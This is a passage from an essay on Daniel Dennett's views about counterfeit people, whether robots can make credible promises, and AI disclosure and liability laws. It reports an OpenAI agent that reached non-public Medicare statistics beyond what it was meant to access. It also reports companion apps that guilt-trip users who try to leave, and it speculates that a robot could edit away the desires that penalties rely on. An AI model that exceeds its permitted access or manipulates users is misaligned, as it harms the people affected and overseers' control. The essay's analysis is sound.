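In the remaining sense of the word, something is "counterfeit" if it passes for a person but lacks the capacities of the sixth condition, which are to examine its own desires, to give reasons for what it does, and to change in response to better reasons. Dennett denied that the LLMs of 2023 had these capacities, but he had no argument that machines must lack them. One version of a chatbot could be counterfeit and a later one not, and the change need not come from any single improvement. If a machine with these capacities told a caller that it was a human being, she could blame the machine itself for the lie.

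## The robot that signs a contract

Dennett thought that even a machine that met all six conditions of personhood could lack something that people have. He explained what that was in his 2019 essay for WIRED, where he recalled once challenging students in a Tufts seminar on artificial agents and autonomy to give him the specifications for a robot that could sign a binding contract with a person.

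The robot had to sign on its own behalf and not as a surrogate for a human owner, so a program that orders paper in its owner's name would not qualify. Dennett wanted to know what it would take for a robot to have, and to deserve, the legal status of a morally responsible agent, not how it might understand the clauses or hold the pen. Some human beings, including small children and some disabled people who have legal guardians, don't have that status and can't sign such contracts.

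### Nothing to lose

People sign contracts largely because they can't be sure of each other. A householder who pays a builder in advance relies partly on the builder's honesty, but also on what the builder would lose by taking the money and disappearing. A stranger's promise is credible if he would probably lose more than he would gain by breaking it.

Dennett asked what a robot would lose by breaking a promise. Locking it in a cell would hardly trouble it, unless someone had installed "artificial wanderlust", a desire to roam that the robot could not ignore or switch off. Dismantling it would be more drastic, but would not kill it if a copy of its design and software survived. Dennett concluded that robots, like Superman, are "too invulnerable to be able to make a credible promise".

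To show how much human morality depends on our being vulnerable, Dennett imagined that people could make backups of themselves every week. Someone could then dive headfirst off a high bridge on Saturday without a bungee cord. When Friday night's backup went online on Sunday morning, he would not remember the dive, but he could enjoy the video of his apparent death. A few weeks after the essay appeared, Dennett said in a debate with David Chalmers in Brooklyn that complete backups would change human relations dramatically and that he personally did not want that to happen (transcript: *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, Brockman, 2019).

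Suppose the diver had borrowed your car on Saturday morning, promised to return it, and driven it off the bridge. The man who wakes on Sunday doesn't remember the promise, but you do, and a court could still make him pay for the car. Backups would remove much of the fear of death and make it harder to say who owes what, but people with backups would still mind poverty, prison and disgrace. Dennett's argument about robots depends on the assumption that robots would not mind any equivalent of these.

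That assumption is doubtful for a machine with goals, because a backup doesn't restore lost time. If an agent has to get an order delivered by Friday and a court switches it off until Monday, it has failed, even though it comes back intact. In *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, Dennett treated a reversible shutdown as a serious harm, calling HAL's disconnection an assault, and he took HAL's guilt seriously even though HAL was easy to copy. So whether a machine has anything to lose depends on its goals as well as on how easily it can be copied.

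The two essays are consistent about guilt. A court could find HAL guilty of murder without knowing how to punish him, and a bank that knew this would be unwise to lend him money.

### The price of being trusted

Dennett's six conditions of personhood do not include having something to lose. In 2019 he allowed that an artificial agent might in principle be as autonomous as any person, but he still doubted its promises. His books on free will help explain why he would ask for more than autonomy.

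In *Elbow Room* (1984), Dennett argued that people can be responsible for their actions even if all those actions have causes, because responsibility depends on how well an agent can control itself in response to reasons. His example of poor control was the digger wasp *Sphex*. She leaves a paralysed cricket at the mouth of her burrow, checks inside, and then comes out to drag the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the mouth and checks the burrow again, and she may repeat this dozens of times. A responsible agent would notice that it had already checked. It could also understand the threat of a penalty and change its plans, so threatening it would have some point.

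*Freedom Evolves* (2003) considers why such agents would accept being held responsible. Dennett drew on the economist Robert Frank, who had asked how people convince others that they will keep a promise even when they would gain by breaking it. Frank answered that they do so largely through their emotions. Someone who would feel wretched about cheating a partner has a reason not to cheat even if nobody would find out. Other people can often tell that he is like this, so they choose to deal with him. Dennett thought that, similarly, people must accept blame in order to get credit. Most people are willing to do so, because otherwise they would be excluded from everything that requires trust.

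Dennett defended the same bargain in *Just Deserts* (2021), a debate with the philosopher Gregg Caruso, who denies that anyone deserves punishment in the sense that retribution requires. Dennett also rejected retribution for its own sake, but he thought wrongdoers deserve punishment roughly as a footballer deserves a penalty for a foul, because accepting the penalties is part of being allowed to play. Caruso would restrain dangerous people without blaming them, as health officials quarantine someone with an infectious disease. If Dennett is right about robots, this kind of restraint is all that anyone could justify for a dangerous one, however intelligent it was.

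On this account, a robot can sign a contract only if it responds to reasons, including the threat of a penalty, and has something at stake. A child of six has plenty at stake but can't yet weigh the terms. Dennett's imagined robot might understand the contract better than the lawyers who wrote it and still lose nothing by breaking it.

### Companies have no bodies either

Companies are an obvious difficulty for the argument. A company signs contracts in its own name, and its shareholders are not normally liable for its debts. Nobody can jail it, and it can outlive all its founders. Edward Thurlow, an eighteenth-century Lord Chancellor, is supposed to have complained that corporations have no bodies to punish and no souls to condemn. Banks lend to them anyway, because a court can take a company's money.

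Dennett considered only imprisonment and dismantling, and left out the usual remedy for breach of contract, which is compensation. A robot with its own bank account could pay compensation, and losing the money would matter to it if it needed that money to buy electricity and computing time for its projects.

If a robot signs a contract and its maker then runs a thousand copies of it, the customer needs to know which one must do the work. The law could reduce this problem by treating the copies as one party, as it already treats a company with a thousand employees.

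Dennett could reply that a company's promise is credible only because there are people behind it, such as directors who fear for their jobs and shareholders who fear for their savings. This is true of nearly every company. Still, a bank that lends against a warehouse relies mainly on being able to seize the warehouse, and it could do that even if software ran the company.

So the law could probably make a robot's contract binding, but that wouldn't show that the robot deserves the status Dennett had in mind. Legislators let companies sign contracts because it is convenient, and few people conclude that a company is a morally responsible agent in the way its directors are. Dennett's challenge combines two questions, whether a robot could be a party to a contract and whether it could be morally responsible for keeping it. The example of companies makes it fairly clear that the answer to the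 first is yes, but it leaves the second open.

There is also a practical reason to be wary of such robots, which is that they could protect their makers from the strict liability that Dennett wanted in 2023. Suppose a firm gives its robot £10,000 and lets it sign contracts for work that could cause £1 million of damage. If the work goes wrong and only the robot is liable, the customer recovers £10,000 and the firm owes nothing.

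### Building in something to lose

Dennett partly conceded that engineers could make a robot vulnerable. He wrote that artificial agents would not share our vulnerability or mortality "without special provision, which might be waived". The wanderlust and a memory that nobody could copy would both be such provisions. He doubted that anyone could make the wanderlust foolproof, because an AI with enough cunning and self-knowledge might disable it.

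That is a higher standard than we set for people. Some debtors flee abroad and some prisoners escape, but contracts still work because the likely loss is usually large enough to deter people from breaking them. Others could also enforce the robot's penalties. A bank could hold its money, and a court could control access to its memory, just as the state keeps the keys to a prison.

But Dennett's worry about self-knowledge is harder to answer when combined with his requirement that a responsible agent be able to examine and change its desires. A robot that could do this by editing its own code might delete whichever desire the penalty was supposed to frustrate, whereas a man who dreads prison can't stop dreading it by deciding to. So an ability that helps qualify the robot as responsible could also make it impossible to punish.

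Dennett's earlier distinction between persuading yourself and taking a pill suggests a solution, because deleting a desire would be like taking the pill. If the robot could change its desires only by giving itself reasons, it would be in much the same position as a person. Engineers would have to lock it out of parts of its own code, though the lock would not need to be perfect.

The bigger problem with such a robot may be moral. Punishment can work only if the robot has interests that people can damage, and perhaps feelings that they can hurt. Dennett wrote in the same essay that tools have no rights and should not have such feelings. Anyone who gave them to a robot to make a contract enforceable might have created something with a claim to decent treatment.

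He also saw no need to take that risk, because there was already a "surfeit of natural conscious agents" to do any work that requires one. In the debate with Chalmers, he said that conscious AI was possible in the way a bridge across the Atlantic is, and that many such projects are not worth the cost or the trouble they would cause. This is a better argument against building the contract-signing robot than the claim that nobody could ever believe its promises.

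### Whether trust needs punishment

Peter Hankins disliked the argument for a different reason. In *Consciousness Not Needed*, a post on his blog Conscious Entities, he called it "a bit bleak" to suggest that we can't trust anything that can't be imprisoned, executed or otherwise sanctioned. He preferred to imagine future conscious machines proving for themselves that virtue is its own reward.

Hankins is right about promises in general. People rely on their friends' promises without working out how they would punish a friend who broke one. Dennett's choice of Superman as an example is odd, because people in the stories believe his promises. They know his character and have seen him keep his word. A binding contract is a special kind of promise, designed for people who don't know each other well enough to rely on character alone.

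Dennett could have drawn on *Freedom Evolves* to answer Hankins. On Frank's account, an honest friend who broke a promise would suffer guilt. A virtuous machine that minded having done wrong would be vulnerable in the same way, even if no court could punish it. In 2019 Dennett considered only what other people could do to a robot that broke a promise, although he had earlier found that much of the penalty lies in the promiser's own feelings.

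It would still be difficult to know whether a machine had a conscience. A blush is informative partly because it is hard to fake, but a chatbot can easily produce an apology. But because machines can be copied, people could check a machine's honesty in a way they can't check each other's. They could put thousands of copies in situations where each would gain by breaking a promise, and count how many kept it. The results would be good evidence, provided the copies couldn't tell a test from a real situation.

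If nearly all the copies kept their promises, people could reasonably rely on the machine, just as they rely on a bridge that engineers have tested. But a bridge makes no promises. To hold the machine to its word, people would also have to be able to demand an explanation when it broke a promise and expect it to change as a result.

### What Dennett meant by an agent

Dennett wrote in the 2019 essay that the AI systems of the time were helpless, in the sense of "not being agents at all". Yet in 1997 he had attributed beliefs and desires to Deep Blue and called it "an agent restricted to playing chess". Computers had not become less capable since then, so either he had changed his view or he was using "agent" in a different sense.

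Hankins suspected that Dennett's view had changed. He had the impression that Dennett would once have treated agency as "a little fuzzy round the edges" and a matter of explanatory stances, but now seemed to be defending a sharp boundary. Hankins did not criticize him for this, since he thought a philosopher should let his outlook develop with experience.

Most of the evidence suggests that Dennett was using the word "agent" more strictly. He explained in the same sentence that the machines could not be "moved by reasons" presented to them, a phrase he took from Kant. In the 1997 HAL essay, he had used the phrase as a test of responsibility, to describe what a brainwashed defendant might have lost. By 2019 he was using it as a test of agency. A dog would not be an agent by this test either, because nobody can reason a dog out of chasing a cat.

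Dennett used "agent" in the same way in the debate, saying that people should stop "treating AIs as agents when they're not". But he was not consistent. The 2019 essay itself calls Watson a "bedridden agent". A few years later, commenting on the DigiDan experiment, he again called chess computers agents, though very limited ones, so he had evidently not abandoned his account of Deep Blue.

The change in meaning is only part of the explanation. Dennett also told Chalmers that the deep-learning systems of the time were wonderful at finding patterns, but that nobody had yet built them into anything like an agent with its own goals. This factual claim about the technology was reasonable for a program that sorted photographs, but less so for AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which you could predict only by supposing that it wanted to win.

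### Tools, colleagues and the middle ground

Dennett's slogan that we should make "tools, not colleagues" depends on the stricter meaning. In the debate, he defined an artificial colleague as somebody who could "take responsibility to be a co-author and be morally responsible for decisions made". He feared that people would have good reasons to hand major decisions to smart tools that could not bear this responsibility. When an audience member suggested that AI might make better decisions than people do, he asked whether they would want an AI to try them for a terrible crime. He deliberately chose a case he thought could go either way, and admitted that judges can be all too human.

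He also expected the difference between tools and colleagues to be hardest to maintain in the care of old people. Companies would have good commercial reasons to make their machines seem human, because customers would want companionship as well as practical help, such as having their teeth brushed. He disliked the prospect of millions of old people settling for a companion that was "a fake in most important regards".

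The computer scientist Stuart Russell had asked Dennett whether he saw any middle ground between conscious entities and tools, a possibility the slogan left out. Russell suggested that a program with explicit goals in the real world might be extremely competent at achieving them without being conscious. Dennett agreed that very intelligent systems could exist without being conscious in any interesting way. He said they would lack the ability to examine their own inner states, then to examine that examination, and so on indefinitely.

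Dennett's answer allows for the middle ground but doesn't name it. Programs like Russell's are agents by the 1997 standard, but they can't take responsibility as a colleague can. Calling them tools is accurate about who should be responsible but misleading about how they behave, because unlike a hammer, they select what to act on.

Chalmers doubted that companies would stop at tools. He compared the AI Dennett wanted to Google Maps, which shows you a route and leaves you to follow it. But Tesla had already added a button that made the car follow the route itself on some roads. Chalmers expected competition in finance and war to take people out of many more decisions, because people would be too slow. Dennett answered that if genuinely autonomous AI was inevitable, "we're in for a very bad future indeed". His more immediate fear was that people would give machines "more autonomy than they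 can handle".

### The agent in the Medicare portal

One of OpenAI's agents provided an example of Russell's middle ground on 18 June 2026, when it gained access to non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the agent was researching public medical spending at the time. OpenAI said the incident was unintentional and that its review had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

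By the standard Dennett applied to Deep Blue, the agent, not OpenAI's engineers, opened the portal. It was looking for figures and found a way to get them that the company had not intended.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered for this rather than the agent. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, in The Straits Times, describes how he flew from the United States to a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October and opened with an apology. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, had declined to appear. Kwon also had to answer for a delay that people had caused. OpenAI had learned of the access in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly available address.

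Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to anyone affected. He then conceded that this had been a mistake and that it was better to inform them even with partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The exchange shows what Dennett required of a responsible agent. The committee could ask Kwon for a reason and criticise it, and he could say what would change. The model might have apologised just as fluently if the committee had questioned it, but nobody would have known whether the apology committed it to anything.

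Some experts wanted OpenAI charged, as the title of Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) indicates. Kwon told the hearing that the company would now notify those affected by a breach immediately. OpenAI could still decide for itself then whether to report a breach. In November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that Australia would make reporting mandatory and create a regulator that could impose significant penalties on AI companies. If Parliament passes the law, OpenAI will have more to lose by breaking Kwon's promise.

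## Disclosure laws compared with Dennett's ban

Australia's proposed law concerns AI systems that break into other people's computers, but other governments already have laws about AI systems that could pass as people. Most of these laws require AI to disclose that it is AI, an idea Dennett took from Harari, and leave out the harsher parts of Dennett's 2023 proposal. The main examples are Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, California's 2018 statute on bots and 2025 statute on companion chatbots, and China's rules on human-like AI services, which took effect in July 2026.

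### What the laws forbid

Dennett wanted to ban the creation of counterfeit people, but Article 50 lets companies make their systems as human-like as they please, provided that users know they are dealing with AI. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 50*, requires a company that supplies an AI system meant to interact directly with people to design it so that they learn it is AI by the time the interaction begins. The company can omit the notice if this would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect".

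In *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the Commission adds that regulators should interpret this exception narrowly. It also limits the duty to two-way exchanges in which the AI itself communicates with a person. Suppose a swindler on a dating app asks a chatbot for affectionate messages and pastes them into the chat himself. His victim would get no notice, because the chatbot doesn't communicate with her directly. The swindler may not be a counterfeit person in Dennett's sense either, since he is a real man whom the police could arrest.

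AI agents are a harder case, because their makers often don't know whom the agents will contact. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The EU AI Act's Transparency Rules*, the draft guidelines on Article 50 told providers to design such agents to disclose that they are AI in every situation where they might meet a human. An agent that phones a restaurant would therefore have to identify itself as an AI even if another machine might answer.

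Article 50 exempts systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime, so a police chatbot can pose as a person. Dennett listed governments among those likely to abuse counterfeit people, so he had reason to distrust such an exemption.

California's Bolstering Online Transparency Act (2018) predates Dennett's essay and is much narrower than the ban he proposed. It forbids people to use a bot online to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity, but only if they also mean to deceive that person about the content of the message in order to sell something or influence a vote. The law probably would not have covered the Zurich researchers' accounts on Reddit, since the researchers were neither selling anything nor campaigning in an election. It probably would not cover the fake grandchild who telephones for $100 either, though ordinary fraud law does.

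The state's companion-chatbot law, Senate Bill 243 (2025), applies to systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. If a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, its operator must clearly notify users that it is not human. The operator must also have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they should take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

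The European Union bans one kind of imitation outright. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act to prohibit systems intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban, which applies from 2 December 2026, also covers systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. A label saying "made by AI" would be no defence, because the regulation describes the wrong as sexual violence and an attack on the victim's dignity, which the victim suffers even if every viewer knows the image is fake.

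### Who is liable and whether intent matters

Dennett wanted developers to be strictly liable for any misuse of their products. Article 50 divides responsibility between the "provider", who develops and markets a system, and the "deployer", who uses it professionally. The provider is responsible for the notice and the hidden marks, and the deployer for visible labels on published material. Regulators don't have to prove that either meant to deceive anyone, although they can consider intent when they set a fine. The provider can be fined for a missing notice, but if a swindler disables the notice and robs someone, Article 50 does not make the provider repay the victim.

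The AI Act also leaves out private individuals. The European Commission confirms that it does not apply, for example, to someone who makes deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreads them on social media. Dennett's ban on "passing along" counterfeits would cover that person, just as forgery law covers someone who knowingly spends a single fake note.

Of the four laws, California's 2018 act is closest to the usual idea of fraud, because the state must prove intent to mislead. This requirement protects a company whose customers simply failed to notice they were talking to a bot. It also makes the law hard to enforce, since a company can say it gave its bot a human name just to be friendly. Senate Bill 243 avoids this difficulty because its test is what a reasonable user would believe.

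### What must carry a mark

The European rules come closest to Dennett's proposal on watermarks. Providers must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect. The Omnibus delayed this duty until 2 December, but only for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026. Everything else in Article 50 has applied since August.

There are many exceptions, including source code and standard editing. Deployers must also label deepfakes visibly or audibly, because the hidden mark is not enough. They must label AI-written text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

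Dennett wanted the mark to be almost indelible, whereas Article 50 requires it to be robust only "as far as this is technically feasible". Marks in text may not be very robust, because rewording a passage can remove a statistical watermark. Dennett also wanted phones and televisions to detect the mark and interrupt the message, but Article 50 does not require their makers to provide this.

California's AI Transparency Act (2024) requires large providers to put hidden marks in images, video and audio, but not in text. If a provider discovers that a customer has disabled the marking, it must revoke the customer's licence within 96 hours. A 2025 amendment requires large online platforms to detect these marks and tell users about them, starting in 2027. This requirement is the nearest equivalent to Dennett's detecting devices, but it would not help with typed conversations, where chatbots pass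 as human most easily.

### The penalties

Breaches of Article 50 carry fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for smaller ones. The maximum fine is therefore €30 million for a large company with a turnover of €1 billion, and €60,000 for a small firm with a turnover of €2 million, even if the small firm's whole business is impersonating people. When the EU's AI Office imposes the fine, the money goes into the EU budget, not to the people deceived.

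| Rule | What it forbids or requires | Who answers for it | Intent required | Heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett's proposal | No making or passing along counterfeit people | Developers, executives and anyone who removes a watermark | Not for developers' liability | Life in prison |
| EU, Article 50 | Notices, hidden marks and visible labels | Providers and professional users | No | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
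| California, 2018 | No deceptive bots in sales or elections | Whoever uses the bot | Yes | $2,500 per violation, under the state's unfair competition law |
| California, 2025 | Notices and protection against self-harm | Operators of companion chatbots | No | Damages of at least $1,000 per violation |

Senate Bill 243 is the only one of these laws that expressly lets an injured user sue. None of them carries a prison sentence, so a company has a reason to break them if it expects to earn more from an undisclosed machine than it would pay in fines.

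### A federal ban in the United States

Marcus wants Congress to go further by forbidding companies to present machine output as human and developing the means to enforce the ban. He argues that the law has to be federal because the national government is trying to weaken the states' power to regulate AI. He also demands that chatbots stop using the first person, which would affect even systems that openly identify themselves as AI. One of his readers suggested that users start immediately by telling each chatbot to refer to itself by its product name.

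When Marcus wrote this in 2026, the Senate already had a bill that would do part of what he wanted. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. It would require every chatbot to disclose, at the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes, that it is not human, and would forbid it to claim otherwise. It would also ban AI companions for minors, but it would not stop chatbots from saying "I" or make developers liable for all misuse of their products.

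The first-person rule may also be less effective than Marcus hopes. ELIZA drew people into intimate conversations largely by asking them about themselves, and a companion chatbot could still write "You deserve so much better than him," which doesn't use the first person.

### If the wrong is deception

In *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026), the Commission lists fraud, impersonation, consumer deception and large-scale manipulation among the risks that Article 50 addresses. It expects that people who know they are dealing with AI will make informed decisions and protect themselves. On this view, counterfeit people wrong us by misleading us about what we are talking to, and an effective notice removes the wrong.

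Much of Dennett's text supports this reading, especially the word "counterfeit" and his reliance on a watermark. A reader commenting on Masley's blog concluded that a chatbot which acknowledges what it is cannot be a counterfeit person, however human it seems. The same reader wondered whether Dennett's severe language and penalties implied a deeper objection. They need not, since the law of forgery is also severe, and a note with "specimen" printed across it is not a forgery.

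A field experiment suggests that disclosure can have a large effect. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to receive sales calls from human workers or a voice chatbot. The undisclosed chatbot sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When it identified itself as a chatbot at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80 per cent. Customers thought the same chatbot was less knowledgeable and less empathetic when it disclosed what it was.

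The result also shows why companies won't disclose voluntarily. A seller who disclosed would have lost four sales in five to a competitor who didn't. The result doesn't show that the lost customers avoided a bad deal, since some may have turned down an offer that would have suited them.

Disclosure has much less effect on how persuasive arguments are. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly 95 per cent of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far their views moved.

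If deception is the only wrong, the label did not fail, because people who knew the source and still found the argument convincing were not deceived about it. The messages also did not appeal to the writer's own experience, unlike the supposed assault survivor's comments on Reddit, where a label would have exposed the testimony as false. The finding is more worrying for Dennett, because his paragraph on democracy was about companies and governments talking people into convictions, and a label does little to prevent that.

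### If the wrong is exploitation

Dennett also believed that people can hardly resist treating a fluent machine as a person. If so, a company can profit from that response even after telling its customers that they are talking to a machine. The woman with the sore knee may know that her chatbot is software and still take comfort when it says it cares. Freire and colleagues call this "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing a face in a cloud, which people do even though they know it is a cloud. They suggest that knowing one is talking to a machine may not be enough to prevent the response.

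The evidence suggests that labels weaken people's emotional response to AI without removing it. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants received AI-written replies about their emotional situations. Participants rated the replies as more empathic and supportive when told that a human had written them. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) studied closeness between strangers in two experiments with 492 participants. In emotional conversations, an AI partner created more closeness than a human partner did, but only when participants believed that the AI was human.

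Both results favour disclosure, but they come from brief encounters. A companion app has months to build an attachment, and its users have known from the start that they were talking to AI. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,200 user goodbyes to popular companion apps. In more than a third of them, the app responded with a tactic such as making the user feel guilty for leaving. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, these tactics increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained the increase.

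The study did not compare labelled with unlabelled chatbots, so it can't show how much a notice would help. It does show that a company can manipulate customers who already know they are talking to a chatbot. Repeating the notice may even do harm. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argue in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* (2026) that some people confide in a chatbot because it is not human, and that reminders could make isolated people more distressed. The paper reports no trial, but its argument is a reason to test California's three-hour reminders before other states copy them.

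China's rules deal with exploitation most directly. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 covered services that imitate human personality and engage users emotionally. It required providers to tell users they were talking to AI, remind them to pause after two hours of continuous use, and let them leave easily. It also barred providers from designing services with the goal of replacing social contact or inducing addiction. That last rule would apply even to an honestly labelled companion, which Article 50 would permit.

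An early version of Senate Bill 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to keep their chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. Legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill. The final law deals mainly with disclosure, suicide and sexual material, which are easier to define than excessive charm. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act is more general and bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. A companion chatbot that discloses it is an AI could still break this rule, but a regulator would have to prove the harm.

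The clearest support for the exploitation reading comes from Dennett's conversation with the journalist Tom Chatfield. Dennett wanted legal penalties for making counterfeit people, but he also said that making an AI more human should be "a mark of shame, not pride". He seems to have wanted the law to punish those who make machines that pass as people, and public disapproval to discourage the human touches that make even a labelled machine hard to resist. On this reading, his ban would permit a labelled companion chatbot, but he would still have disapproved of the company that sold it.

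### If the wrong is that nobody answers for what the machine does

A third possibility is that counterfeit people are harmful because nobody is accountable for their promises. Chatfield understood Dennett to be worried about contracts, obligations and consequences, which all depend on being able to hold someone to account. A label warns people that they are talking to something that can't be held to account, but it doesn't provide someone who can.

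A Canadian case illustrates the difference. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It wrongly told him that he could apply for the reduction after his trip. When he sought the money, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered Air Canada to pay him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision depended on whether the airline was responsible for what the chatbot told Moffatt, not on whether he knew that he was talking to a machine.

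Article 50 makes an exception for AI-written text on public affairs, which needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone has accepted editorial responsibility for it. Readers may not know that a machine wrote the article, but they have a publisher to complain to or sue. This exception would be hard to justify if the only wrong were deceiving readers about the author.

Dennett's demand for strict liability suggests that he cared about accountability, as does his argument that a robot can't make a credible promise. But in the 2023 essay, liability mainly serves to make developers keep the watermarks. His concern about deception therefore best explains what he wanted to make a crime, while his concern about exploitation explains why he thought telling people to be careful wouldn't be enough. His concern about accountability explains why he aimed the law at companies. Accountability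 would still be necessary even if every machine were identified as a machine.

### Laws that deny AI personhood

Some American states have tried to settle in advance whether an AI system could be held legally responsible for its actions. Utah's House Bill 249 (2024) forbids state and local government to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, as well as for bodies of water, plants, nonhuman animals, the weather and astronomical objects. Idaho passed a similar law in 2022, and North Dakota excluded AI from its definition of a person in 2023.

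These statutes and Dennett both deny personhood to present chatbots, but Dennett does so because they lack higher-order desires. Utah's statute uses species as the test of personhood, so its list would exclude any nonhuman being, even a machine that met all six of his conditions. The list also doesn't distinguish agents from other things. It groups a lake, which has no beliefs or desires, with a dog and a chess computer, which have both on his theory.

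Companies also have legal personhood, so it is not quite Dennett's subject. In practice, denying it to AI mainly prevents developers from shifting their debts onto a machine. Dennett would have approved of that, whatever the legislators thought about minds.

Two lesser-known laws come closer to his distinction. Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, also from 2024, says that a business accused of breaking consumer law can't defend itself by saying that generative AI made the statement or committed the act. California's Assembly Bill 316 (2025) applies a similar rule more widely. It prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system caused the alleged harm autonomously.

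Neither law imposes strict liability, so a defendant can still argue that it took proper care or that something else caused the harm. But under the Californian rule, a court can accept that a machine chose its own way to a goal and still hold the company responsible. Dennett similarly credited Deep Blue with beating Kasparov without holding it responsible for anything.
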